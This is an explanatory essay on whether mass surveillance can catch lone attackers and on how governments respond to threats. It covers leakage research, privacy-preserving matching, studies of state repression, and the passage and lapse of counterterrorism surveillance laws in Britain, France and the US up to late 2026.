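Monitoring foreign terrorists will miss an attacker who never contacts one. But such attackers are often less secretive than their isolation suggests. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, studied 120 lone actors from across Europe and found that they had often announced their intent to commit terrorism. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2017) examined 55 cases and found that most lone actors were poor at keeping secrets, generally giving away their motives and capabilities months or even years ahead.

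When someone tells another person or an online audience that they intend to attack a target, researchers call it leakage. Leakage gives friends and relatives a chance to stop an attack without anyone monitoring the population. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* found that leakage was significantly more common in averted cases, though it also occurred in most completed ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because some attackers in completed cases may have told someone who never reported it.

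Leakage also has a base-rate problem. In *The Base Rate Study*, 22.6 percent of 2,108 people from the general population knew of someone else's extremist ideology, and 7.8 percent had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. If the second figure held for 260 million American adults, about 20 million people would have a threat to report. Studies that begin with known attackers cannot show how many people make similar threats but never attack.

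A friend may be able to tell whether someone's threat is serious, using knowledge of the person that a computer couldn't get from one message. But friends also misjudge people or protect them, so scanning could help when a threat reaches only strangers or people who don't report it.

Scanning messages and relying on acquaintances both tend to catch people who talk about their plans, so careful attackers can avoid both. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* traces the online posts of Robert Bowers, who attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018. Bowers posted less in the week before the attack, and the only post that counted as leakage, or disclosure of intent to attack, appeared about a minute before he began. Scanning all his posts would have left almost no time to act on an explicit threat.

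### Monitoring that reveals less

Some monitoring can find one thing without exposing everything else. A sniffer dog, for example, can indicate that a suitcase contains explosives without showing its handler what else is inside. Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that each party learns an agreed answer and as little else as possible. The designer has to decide what data goes in, what answer comes out and who may ask for it, and needs a way to check that the data and the answer are genuine.

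A technique called private set intersection lets the police compare a list of suspects with a chemical supplier's list of customers without either side showing its list to the other. The software turns each name into a number, and each side scrambles its numbers by raising them to a secret power, using a form of arithmetic that makes this very hard to undo. Each side then scrambles the other's numbers in the same way, with its own secret power. The order makes no difference, because (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ, so a name on both lists ends up as the same number. The police learn which suspects are customers and how many customers there are, while the supplier learns only how many suspects there are.

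On-device matching works similarly. A phone computes a short fingerprint of each file, compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files, and reports only the matches, so nobody has to read the other files.

Both techniques find only what is already on a list, and a first-time attacker with a new plan may not be on any. An AI model on each phone could look for unfamiliar threats instead, but it would again produce false alarms. At the 0.1 percent false-alarm rate used above, officials would see the data of 330,000 innocent people instead of 330 million. Everyone else would have much more privacy, but the same 330,000 people would still come under suspicion.

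Attackers can evade surveillance by using a second phone, altering a file until its fingerprint changes, or buying under a false name. Whoever controls the list of fingerprints to search for could also add that of a protest leaflet, and a design that hides the list from criminals may hide the addition from the public too.

The rules around a system can also fail. US law required the FBI to track its searches for Americans in the Section 702 data. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that a filtering tool had let agents run searches that no one counted or audited. The tool remained in use until early 2025. Encryption can limit what officials see only if they have no other way to reach the data.

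### What AI changes by 2026

Language models can now follow a long conversation, translate it, and connect it with purchases or travel. The data-mining systems that Schneier criticised in 2006 could do little of this. These abilities could reduce false alarms substantially, especially when a model reviews evidence that the initial screening did not use. They also make it practical to search the contents of everyone's messages, which none of the programmes reviewed by the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2014 did.

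Attackers remain just as rare, and some still write nothing incriminating. If one person in a million is an attacker, half of the people flagged would be attackers only if the system wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent person in a million. A government could at least measure that error rate, because it has millions of innocent people to test the system on.

RUSI's database contains 120 lone actors. If a surveillance system correctly flagged all of them, statisticians could say with 95 percent confidence only that it would miss fewer than about 2.5 percent of similar people. The harder version of Bostrom's problem requires a system that misses no more than 0.03 percent. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 10,000 known attackers, all correctly flagged. Even that result would be weak evidence of how well the system would detect people using a weapon that nobody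 has used before.

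## What research on state repression finds about threat and coercion

Governments may adopt mass surveillance even if it catches few attackers. Their past responses to threats help predict whether they will. Political scientists have studied these responses for decades by comparing countries statistically. They seldom measure surveillance, and the main studies do not measure what individuals can destroy. But several examine how governments treat people who might become dangerous and have not yet done anything, which is the closest parallel to the spread of destructive capability.

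### How researchers measure repression

Governments do not publish how many people they torture, so researchers score each country using the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, produces its own ratings.

| Measure | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Political Terror Scale | 1 to 5, higher is worse | Political imprisonment, torture, disappearance and killing by the state, judged together |
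| CIRI physical integrity index | 0 to 8, higher is better | The same four abuses, each scored from 0 to 2 and added up |
| CIRI empowerment index | 0 to 10, higher is better | Freedom of movement, speech and religion, workers' rights, political participation |
| Freedom House civil liberties index | 1 to 7, higher is worse | Expression and belief, association, the rule of law, personal rights |

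A country scores 1 on the Political Terror Scale if it imprisons nobody for their views and torture is rare, and 5 if state terror reaches the whole population. The Cingranelli-Richards (CIRI) human rights dataset covers 13 rights, not including privacy, and scores each one separately, so researchers can check whether torture and political imprisonment have different causes.

Human rights monitors have become more thorough, so a government that behaved the same way in 1980 and 2010 could get a worse score in 2010. Christopher Fariss (2014) tried to correct for this in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*. He treated a country's true respect for rights as a latent variable, which can't be observed directly but influences many measures. His model combines several datasets, allows for stricter reporting standards over time, and gives each country an estimate with a margin of error.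 After this correction, he found that respect for human rights had improved, a trend the older scores had hidden.

Most studies then run a regression in which each observation is one country in one year:

Score this year = a × score last year + b × threat + c × other conditions + error

The coefficient b estimates the average difference in scores between countries that face more threat and countries that face less but are alike in the other conditions, which usually include wealth, population and democracy. The formula includes last year's score because repression changes slowly. Davenport and Appel (2023), in *The Death and Life of State Repression*, studied spells of repression between 1976 and 2006 and concluded that repression rarely changes unless something disturbs the ruling group.

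A regression like this can mislead if repression provokes the threat as well as responding to it, or if governments act so early that the threat never becomes visible.

### The law of coercive responsiveness

Steven Poe and Neal Tate (1994) set the pattern for this research in *Repression of the Human Right to Personal Integrity in the 1980s*, which covered 153 countries from 1980 to 1987. Civil and international wars increased repression substantially and democracy reduced it, while poverty and a large population had more modest effects. A follow-up with Linda Camp Keith found much the same for 1976 to 1993. Part of the effect of civil war may come from how the terms are defined, since a government fighting one is already using force against some of its own people.

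Davenport wrote in a 2007 review that every statistical study of the subject had found that political conflict increases repression. He called this the law of coercive responsiveness, meaning that authorities generally respond with some form of repression when people challenge the status quo.

The usual explanation is that leaders turn to repression when they expect its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, think it is likely to work, and doubt that persuasion or concessions would do as well. Repression may end the challenge and keep them in office, but it uses up resources, can damage their legitimacy and, in a democracy, can lose them the next election.

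A spreading capability pushes this calculation both toward and away from repression. Stopping plots early becomes more valuable, and cheap monitoring makes it less expensive to try. But a government that can control a scarce ingredient has a good alternative to repression, and a government that expects surveillance to miss most plotters has less reason to pay for it. The reasoning behind the law therefore also explains why a government might not respond to a threat with repression.

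Later research suggests that governments respond differently to different challenges. DeMeritt (2016), in *The Strategic Use of State Repression and Political Violence*, confirms the general finding but describes studies in which it holds only under certain conditions. Sabine Carey compared demonstrations, strikes, riots, guerrilla attacks and revolutions, and found that only guerrilla warfare made repression more likely. Will Moore found that governments tended to switch between repression and concessions when their current approach met with dissent. Davenport himself wrote that researchers do not know whether authorities react to deaths, property damage, strange behaviour, or how often and where people protest.

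Research on the reverse effect, that of repression on dissent, is much less consistent. In some studies repression reduces dissent, in others it increases dissent, and in others it has no effect. Governments keep using repression even though they cannot count on its results, which Davenport calls the "Punishment Puzzle". In *The States Must Be Crazy*, Davenport and Loyle looked for reasons in official US records of action against the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist organisation of the late 1960s and early 1970s.

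Given this puzzle, a government is less likely to give up surveillance just because it works badly. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records, for example, lasted for years despite its poor results. The mixed findings also only partly support Ćirković's worry that surveillance creates new attackers.

### How much terrorism changes what governments do

Terrorism is closer than protest or civil war to the case of one person with a dangerous tool. *Does Terrorism Threaten Human Rights?* (Dreher, Gassebner and Siemers, 2010) examined 111 countries from 1982 to 2002 and found that terrorism "significantly, but not dramatically" reduces respect for physical integrity rights and has no effect on empowerment rights.

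An earlier version of the study, by Dreher, Gassebner and Siemers (2007), in *Does Terror Threaten Human Rights?*, explains the effect through public opinion. Each citizen values security, s, and human rights, h, and most believe that more rights mean less security:

Satisfaction = s(h) + H(h)

A citizen prefers the level of rights, h, at which the benefit of slightly more freedom, H′(h), equals the security the citizen expects to lose by it, −s′(h). After an attack, citizens expect to lose more security for the same gain in freedom. Since each extra bit of freedom is worth less than the one before, its benefit equals this larger loss only at a lower level of rights. The government needs the support of a certain share of citizens and grants no more rights than it must to keep that support, so rights fall.

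Only perceived security matters in this model, so a frightening report about a new weapon could in principle have the same effect as an attack. The model also allows the opposite response, because some citizens may believe that respecting rights makes them safer. Dreher and colleagues say that the Spanish and British governments eventually improved human rights in the Basque and Northern Irish conflicts, once most voters came to see the violence as a vicious circle.

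In the 2007 version, one more attack in a year lowered the physical integrity index by about 0.003, from an average of 5.2 on the scale of 0 to 8. At that rate, it would take almost 300 attacks in a year to lower a country's score by one point. A suicide attack lowered the index by about 0.04, roughly eleven times as much. These figures understate the effect of a long campaign, because a bad score one year tends to carry over into the next. They are also averages over attacks of very different sizes, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a single attack as large as that of September 2001.

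In the earlier version, Dreher and colleagues did find some restriction of civil liberties, using a third measure, the Freedom House index, with data going back to 1973. One more attack lowered that index by 0.001, from an average of 4.4 on a seven-point scale, reversed so that higher is better. The number of people killed had no significant effect. The extra years added about 1,000 observations, which makes a small effect easier to detect. But the Freedom House index also covers torture and control of the police, so this result may partly repeat the finding about physical integrity.

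Dreher and colleagues begin the 2007 version with examples that include President George W. Bush authorising the NSA to intercept calls and emails without warrants. Neither CIRI index would record that. The empowerment index covers speech, religion and movement, and a government can read everyone's email without restricting any of the three. The finding that terrorism has no effect on empowerment rights is therefore almost no evidence about whether terrorism increases surveillance.

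### Whether threats help predict repression

AI will predictably push governments towards surveillance only if threats both have an effect on average and help forecast what a particular government will do. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, Hill and Jones (2014) argued that their field had relied too much on statistical significance, because a factor can be highly significant but almost useless for prediction.

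*Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2014) describes how researchers tested explanations for government violence using cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. They started with a model that contained only income per person and population, then added the causes other scholars had proposed and checked whether the predictions improved. They also used random forests, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. A researcher can scramble the values of one variable and see how much worse the forest's predictions get.

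Few of the proposed causes improved the predictions much. Democracy predicted certain kinds of repression well, but Hill and Jones thought this was partly because the definitions of democracy and repression overlap. For example, a country that jails its opposition will seem both undemocratic and repressive. Some features of legal systems also predicted repression well, as did certain economic and demographic factors.

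In the terrorism study, the number of attacks has an effect on physical integrity that passes a strict test of significance, but it adds little predictive power. Dreher and colleagues report how well each of their models fits the data, on a scale where zero means that the explanatory variables add nothing. For physical integrity, the figure is 0.31 with or without the number of attacks. Someone who already knew a country's previous score, wealth, legal tradition, population and political system could predict its current score only slightly better by also knowing the number of attacks.

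This seriously weakens the claim that the spread of destructive capability forces states to respond in a particular way. It weakens the claim less for catastrophic weapons, because the data include no comparable cases.

### Threats that have not happened yet

Governments do not always wait for people to act before repressing them. By most accounts the American Communist Party behaved quite tamely between the 1930s and the 1960s, yet the authorities repressed it severely. Davenport suggests that the authorities were reacting to the party's goal of replacing the whole political and economic system.

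In *Licensing Repression*, Davenport (2007) argues that leaders can also create the opportunity to repress. By declaring a threat in speeches, congressional hearings and new laws, they make coercion look like protection and so less politically damaging to them. He tested this on the United States from 1948 to 1982, counting political bans and mass arrests in each of 140 quarters. Dissent increased repression by about the same amount whether it was violent or peaceful. But periods in which leaders had declared threats had two to six times as large an effect on repression as dissent did.

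That factor is hard to interpret, because it compares a whole period with a single event. In one version of the analysis, the Vietnam years had about twice as much repression as the period of President Truman and Senator McCarthy, while each extra riot or armed attack raised repression by 1.4 percent. At that rate, about 50 extra riots or attacks in a quarter would also double repression. Davenport used the period each quarter fell in as a stand-in for what leaders said, so anything else that changed between periods could explain the difference. The largest effect belonged to the Carter years, which, as he notes, most people remember as unusually peaceful. The study gives stronger evidence that repression can exceed the dissent it responds to than that leaders' declarations cause the excess.

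Ragnhild Nordås and Christian Davenport tested anticipation more directly in *Fight the Youth* (2013). Young people are more likely than others to protest and rebel, and governments know it. Nordås and Davenport found that governments are more repressive during a youth bulge, when people aged 15 to 24 make up an exceptionally large part of the population (*Guest Post by Ragnhild Nordås*). They counted political arrests, torture, disappearances and killing as repression. The relationship held when they accounted for the actual amount of protest.

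A youth bulge is probably the best parallel to the spread of destructive capability. Like a cheap weapon, it increases the number of people who could cause trouble, though almost none of them will. One difference is that a government can see a youth bulge in any census but may not notice that a dangerous skill has become common. Countries with many young people also tend to be poor and to have fast-growing populations, and statistical controls may not account for every such difference.

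Civil wars often spread, so a government with a war next door has reason to fear one at home. In *Contagious Rebellion and Preemptive Repression* (2014), Nathan Danneman and Emily Ritter weighted conflicts by proximity and found that governments violate human rights more as civil war becomes more common in their neighbourhood. They interpret this as an attempt to prevent civil war at home. But fighters and weapons also cross borders, so some of these governments may have been responding to a capability their own people already had.

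Ritter and Courtenay Conrad then showed, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), that repression is hard to study because governments anticipate dissent. Suppose two governments face the same danger of unrest and each arrests 50 activists a year. One makes its arrests early and faces 2 protests, while the other waits and faces 20. A researcher who compared protests with arrests would find no relationship, although the danger of unrest caused every arrest in both countries. Researchers can count only the protests that prevention failed to stop, which are a biased sample of the threats a government faced.

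To get around this, Ritter and Conrad used rainfall. Rain keeps some people from protesting and presumably has little else to do with repression, so it creates differences in protest that no government caused. With data from African provinces and US states, they found that dissent had no significant effect on later repression where governments also repress preventively. Rain may keep the police at home too, which would weaken the method, and it hardly affects someone building a weapon indoors. Still, the result suggests that the law of coercive responsiveness is least reliable for governments that act first.

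Peter Carey's *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* comes closest to treating capability itself as a cause of repression. Carey separates what a group demands from its capacity to force the government to agree. In his model, a government divides a fixed budget between deterring a group that is already active and preventing another from organising. It represses freely when it has plenty of money, but has to rank the groups when money is short. Using data on political organisations, Carey finds that governments prioritise repressing capable groups over those that demand a great deal but can do little.

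On this account, a tool that makes someone more dangerous could move them up the government's list even if their beliefs stayed the same. But a government can only rank groups it knows about, and it has never heard of most lone attackers. Watching everyone may appeal to officials as a way to draw up the list. Carey's model also requires the government to spend its whole budget on repression, so it cannot show whether officials would rather restrict a material or protect a target.

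Money seems to affect whether governments act early or late. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues built separate indices of prevention and suppression, and found that extra government resources increase prevention but not suppression. If governments spend some of the extra money on surveillance, surveillance could grow even when the threat does not.

### From dissent to destructive capability

The studies of youth bulges and neighbouring wars make it reasonable to expect some governments to act against a spreading capability before anyone uses it. But leaders would have to see the capability as a threat, and most of this research concerns threats to their own hold on power. A drone attack on a power station is unlikely to bring down the government. Terrorism is a closer comparison because terrorists often threaten the public directly, but the terrorism studies measure responses to attacks that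 have already happened. None of these studies examines how governments respond to a danger that comes from unknown individuals, threatens mainly the public and has not yet led to an attack.

The form of the response is even less certain. Repression scores mostly record violence, which need not rise with surveillance. Davenport warns that researchers who study one method of control at a time may mistake a change of method for a reduction in repression. During the McCarthy period, for example, US officials relied more on congressional hearings that denounced communists than on mass arrests. A government that starts to read its opponents' messages may need to arrest fewer of them, which would improve its physical integrity score.

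The terrorism study offers weak evidence of this, since smaller countries in it respect rights more. Dreher and colleagues suggest that small populations cost less to watch, which lets a government allow more freedom. They did not measure surveillance, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, cheaper surveillance might reduce violence in large countries too, but people would have less privacy.

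Threats can also reduce violence by making states stronger. In *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023) estimated how the risk of attack by another state affected repression in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, from 1980 to 2016. The threat of war directly increased physical integrity violations, which they attribute to leaders using national security as cover to crack down on opponents. But it also led states to build up their capacity, for example by collecting more tax, and stronger states committed fewer violations. Artabe and colleagues argue that such states can pay, train and supervise their police better. The same administrative strength would also help a state monitor its citizens, so a threatened government might torture fewer people but increase surveillance.

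Anticipation also makes it harder to tell whether drift or shock explains growing surveillance. If surveillance expands in a year without attacks, the reason may be falling costs, but officials may also be preparing for an attack they expect. If their preparations work, the years with the most surveillance could have the fewest attacks. Counting attacks is therefore a poor way to tell whether fear of individuals led to a new programme. What officials said and wrote when they designed it is better evidence, although they may have exaggerated the danger to win support.

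A direct test would track surveillance powers year by year in countries where the same capability became available at different times. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the capability itself from the effects of attacks that used it and of the falling cost of surveillance. This would be hard for digital technology, because the phones and networks that give individuals new abilities also make those individuals easier to watch.

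## Surveillance laws after terrorist attacks: how they pass and whether they end

Surveillance barely shows up in the data on repression, but legislatures publish most of the laws that authorise it. Researchers can therefore count the powers that different countries adopted after the same attack and check years later whether those powers still exist.

Classifying surveillance laws by their text misses powers that governments read into them in secret. In 2001 the US Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand records for terrorism investigations. In 2006 a secret court accepted that the section also covered the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, a much larger power than a reader would have found in the text. The public learned of this only through a leak in 2013.

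### The same shock, different laws

*Legislative Response to International Terrorism* (Epifanio, 2011) records which of 30 kinds of regulation 20 Western democracies adopted between 2001 and 2008. Some let officials intercept, collect or store communications. Others changed how long the police could hold terrorism suspects without charge, or tightened immigration rules. All 20 countries strengthened their laws, but only some went far: Britain and the United States adopted the full range, while Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries were reluctant to cut deeply into civil rights.

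These governments had all watched the same attacks, and their citizens had access to much the same technology, so neither the shock nor the spread of capability can explain why Britain went so much further than Sweden. Epifanio attributes the differences between countries to a combination of their risk of attack and their politics.

Shor's *Constructing a Global Counterterrorist Legislation Database* covers 1,131 laws from 219 countries and territories. New laws became gradually more common after 1945 and peaked in late 2001 and 2002, but this trend did not match the trend in attacks. Outside pressure is part of the reason. On 28 September 2001 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1373, which required every member state to act against terrorist groups and their fundraising, and set up a committee to check that they did. The United States also pressed its allies to legislate.

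Pokalova's *Legislative Responses to Terrorism* (2015) found that the best predictors of new counterterrorism laws changed after 2001. Before then, states were more likely to legislate if more terrorist organisations operated on their territory. Afterwards, this domestic threat became a poorer predictor, and the best predictors were whether a state already had counterterrorism laws and whether it had joined the War on Terror. States with existing laws may pass more because those laws created agencies that ask for more powers, or because those states have a lasting reason to legislate.

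### Why governments copy some countries and ignore others

In *The “Peer-Effect” in Counterterrorist Policies* (2014), Neumayer, Plümper and Epifanio argue that governments copy countries that face a similar threat. When one country protects its airports and public buildings better, terrorists may attack a softer target in another country, but only if that country's citizens are targets of about equal value to them.

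Suppose a terrorist group values a successful attack on the United States or Britain at 10 and one on Finland at 2, and that any attempt has a 50 percent chance of success. The expected value of an attempt is then 5 in the United States or Britain and 1 in Finland. If the United States cuts the chance of success to 30 percent, an attempt there is worth 3, and Britain becomes the best target. This gives Britain a reason to tighten its own defences, but not Finland, because even if the other two countries cut the chance to 15 percent, an attempt in either would be worth 1.5, still more than one in Finland.

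If countries compete in this way, those under greater threat should pass more measures, each should respond only to others with a similar level of threat, and those that have fallen behind their peers should respond most strongly. Neumayer and colleagues tested these predictions on the same 20 democracies and found evidence largely consistent with them. They could not neatly separate competition from other reasons for copying, such as learning from another country or yielding to a more powerful one. Britain and the United States, for example, face similar threats but are also close allies.

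The peer effect depends on attackers who can choose between countries, as al-Qaeda could, so it may be weaker for attackers who benefit from cheap technology. Someone who builds a weapon in a garage will probably use it nearby, so stricter American laws would not lead that person to attack Britain instead. Governments might still copy one another's laws, but they would have less reason to fear that weaker laws would attract attackers.

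The theory also applies mainly to defensive measures. When a government infiltrates a terrorist group and breaks it up, other countries become safer, so each has an incentive to leave such work to others. Neumayer and colleagues also cite the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who argues that elections encourage governments to provide too much of the security voters can see, such as airport checks, and too little of the kind they cannot. If he is right, voters' fear may explain why governments pass tough laws in public, but it is a poor explanation for secret surveillance programmes.

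### Whether the laws reduce freedom

Researchers disagree about how much these laws affect freedom and whether strong institutions limit the damage. *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt) covers the causes and effects of counterterrorism laws. *Counterterrorist Legislation and Respect for Civil Liberties* (Shor, Baccini and colleagues, 2017) examines what happened after 142 countries passed such laws. *Terrorism, Civil Liberties, and Political Rights* (Hunter, 2016) examines the effects of attacks in 48 democracies.

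| Study | Overall finding | Whether the kind of country matters |
|---|---|---|
| *Much Ado about Nothing?* | Attacks themselves drive government responses, and the laws have few effects | Constitutional constraints do not drive the response |
| Shor and colleagues | A new law has no significant effect on civil liberties in general | Laws do harm in moderately repressive countries |
| Hunter | More numerous and more severe attacks weaken civil liberties | The freest democracies escape the damage |

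Shor and colleagues used data from 1976 to 2009 that score each country on freedom of expression, religion, assembly and movement. In countries with fairly low levels of repression, passing a law raised the odds of moving one step up the repression scale the next year by about 58 percent. A country with a 10 percent chance of becoming more repressive would then have about a 15 percent chance. In more repressive countries, passing a law more than doubled the odds.

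In the freest countries, the laws had no significant effect on repression. Shor and colleagues suggest that courts, officials and the public there are used to these freedoms and resist abuse. In the most repressive countries, the laws seemed to be associated with less repression, but most of those results were not statistically significant, and such governments have little need for a new law to repress people. The main models leave out each country's score from the previous year. Shor and colleagues tried to address this with a separate model of yearly changes.

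Hunter's conclusion that attacks strengthen civil liberties in the freest democracies is doubtful. As attacks rise from none to 598 a year, the highest number in the data, the chance of the best civil liberties score falls by 20 percentage points, the chance of the second-best falls by 14, and the chance of the third-best rises by 35. Hunter bases the conclusion on the 20-point fall, which he reads as a change within countries that already have the best score. But the changes across all the scores add up to zero, apart from rounding, as they must if they describe a typical democracy's chances of getting each score. On that reading, attacks make the best score less likely. The figures support Hunter's overall finding but not the exception for the freest countries.

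The other two results are easier to reconcile. A constitution may do little to stop a frightened parliament from passing a law, while courts and officials still limit how the government uses it.

These findings do not show that the laws have little effect on surveillance. The four freedoms that Shor and colleagues studied do not include privacy, and privacy is only one of many items in the Freedom House score that Hunter used.

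### Whether governments give powers back

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government grew during wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but not all the way back. He called this a ratchet. Governments do sometimes give up emergency powers, though people often shorten Higgs's argument to the claim that they never do. India, for example, repealed its harsh 2002 terrorism law in 2004, although its parliament moved many of the provisions into an older, permanent law the same year.

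Higgs's own version is harder to test, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the crisis. Suppose a government gains ten powers in an emergency and later drops six. If changing technology would have led it to adopt the other four anyway, the emergency had no lasting effect on its powers.

Some of the best evidence comes from Bolleyer's *Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?*, which counts changes to counterterrorism law in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from 1980 to 2013. It reports 431 changes that restricted rights and 134 that relaxed the law, so nearly a quarter were relaxations. It also gives an average of 1.25 restrictions a year before 2001 and 2.55 afterwards. These figures match the totals if they are averages per country after subtracting the relaxations. The law was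 therefore already getting stricter before the September 2001 attacks, and afterwards did so about twice as fast.

Surveillance attracted more restrictions of rights than any of the other six areas of law in the study, but unlike in most of them, the trend was stronger before 2001 than after. In these five countries, legal powers of surveillance seem to have grown more gradually than in response to a sudden shock. However, the study counts every change equally, so a law that opens everyone's messages to inspection counts no more than a small change to police procedure.

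### Britain's temporary law

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It allowed ministers to ban organisations and exclude people from Great Britain, and let the police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian.

The act would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament kept renewing it, and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the powers permanent and applied them to terrorism for any political, religious or ideological cause. Parliament passed it more than a year before the attacks on New York and Washington, and after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland. The ratchet theory predicts that emergency powers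 can become permanent in this way even as the original threat recedes.

The repeated renewals did give governments regular chances to drop individual powers, and ministers let the power to exclude people lapse in 1998. A later expiry date had a clearer effect. After the London bombings of July 2005, the government asked for the power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. Parliament allowed 28, up from 14, but the longer limit would expire unless Parliament renewed it every year. A new government let it lapse in January 2011, and the limit returned to 14 days. This was part of the relaxation that Bolleyer found in British law from the late 2000s.

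These were mostly powers to ban and detain, but Britain also put an expiry date on a surveillance law. In 2014, after the EU's highest court had struck down the European rules on storing communications data, Parliament took four days to pass a replacement that would expire at the end of 2016. It let ministers order phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. The deadline led to a much longer debate and then to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which improved oversight by requiring judges to approve the most intrusive warrants. But the new act was permanent and did not reduce surveillance. It also let ministers order companies to keep records of the internet services people connected to.

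### France's state of emergency

On the night of 13 November 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency. A 1955 law limited it to 12 days unless Parliament approved an extension. Parliament extended it six times, until 1 November 2017. In those two years the police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's approval, and the government placed hundreds of people under house arrest.

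The French government ended the state of emergency only after Parliament had put milder versions of the main emergency powers into ordinary law. Under the new law, the police needed a judge's approval to search a home, and the interior minister could confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them once, then made them permanent in July 2021.

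France's mass surveillance power came from an intelligence law of July 2015, not from the emergency. The government had begun preparing the law before terrorists attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* that January. It let intelligence agencies run algorithms on phone and internet companies' connection data to look for signs of a terrorist threat. This is close to the kind of search that Bostrom's argument requires, since it begins without a named suspect.

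Parliament had approved the algorithms as a trial until the end of 2018. It extended the trial twice, then approved them permanently in 2021 and let them examine web addresses too.

### Section 215

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. Congress had set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but it later made 14 of them permanent. Section 215 was one of the two that kept an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times while the NSA was using it to collect phone records in bulk.

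In 2013, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015 unless Congress renewed it, so its supporters could no longer keep it by blocking reform. It lapsed for a day before the USA Freedom Act restored it on 2 June. The Act also ended the NSA's bulk collection after six months. After that, the records stayed with the phone companies, and the agency had to request those connected with particular numbers.

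The expiry date had existed since 2001, but it did not lead to reform until the public knew what the government was doing. Snowden's leak might have led to reform without the expiry date, but opponents would have found it much easier to block change.

Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and neither version became law. The FBI could still use the old power in investigations that had already begun. For new ones it had to rely on the narrower law from before 2001, which covered the records of only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies. The NSA had already shut down its remaining phone records programme, which had produced little of value, so the government had less reason to push for renewal.

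The same lapse ended a power Congress had designed for lone attackers. Since 2004, the "lone wolf" provision had let investigators seek a court order to watch a foreign suspect in the United States who was preparing for terrorism but had no known link to a terrorist group. The Justice Department said it had never used the provision. Its expiry suggests that fear of dangerous individuals does not reliably drive the growth of surveillance.

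### Section 702

Section 702 also grew out of the response to the September 2001 attacks. After the press revealed the NSA's warrantless interceptions under President Bush, Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and replaced it with Section 702 in 2008. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

Its critics object mainly that the FBI can search the collected messages for Americans' communications without a warrant. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), Congress made 56 other changes to the law that year, including writing the FBI's internal rules for approving searches into the statute.

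*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI failed to count some searches, and supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted only two years. In April 2026 Congress extended the law by 10 days and then by another 45, with the House passing the second extension by 261 votes to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a further extension, and the law expired the next day. It was the first lapse since 2008, according to Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026).

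Democratic support for the law collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Many members who would have trusted another official with these powers did not trust him. The House had not decided that terrorism was less dangerous. Britain's government in the 1970s and France's in 2015 had far less trouble getting their emergency laws renewed.

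The lapse has not yet stopped the surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force continue until they expire. In March 2026, the surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection, so the surveillance can continue until 17 March 2027. The NSA's former general counsel Glenn Gerstell told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid.

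Without a new law, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after that date. Each application must include sworn facts that give the court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. Agencies could hardly do this for the roughly 350,000 people they targeted in 2025, so most of the programme would have to end unless it had another legal basis. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could let the president continue some of the surveillance under rules that Congress had not written.

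In November, supporters of Section 702 were considering restoring it through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defence bill and asked for a warrant requirement. Section 702 was still lapsed on 4 December 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

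The expiry date helped critics win changes in 2024 and may help them win more. But it put at risk a programme that the government's own oversight board had judged valuable. France's algorithms and most of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions, by contrast, had become permanent.

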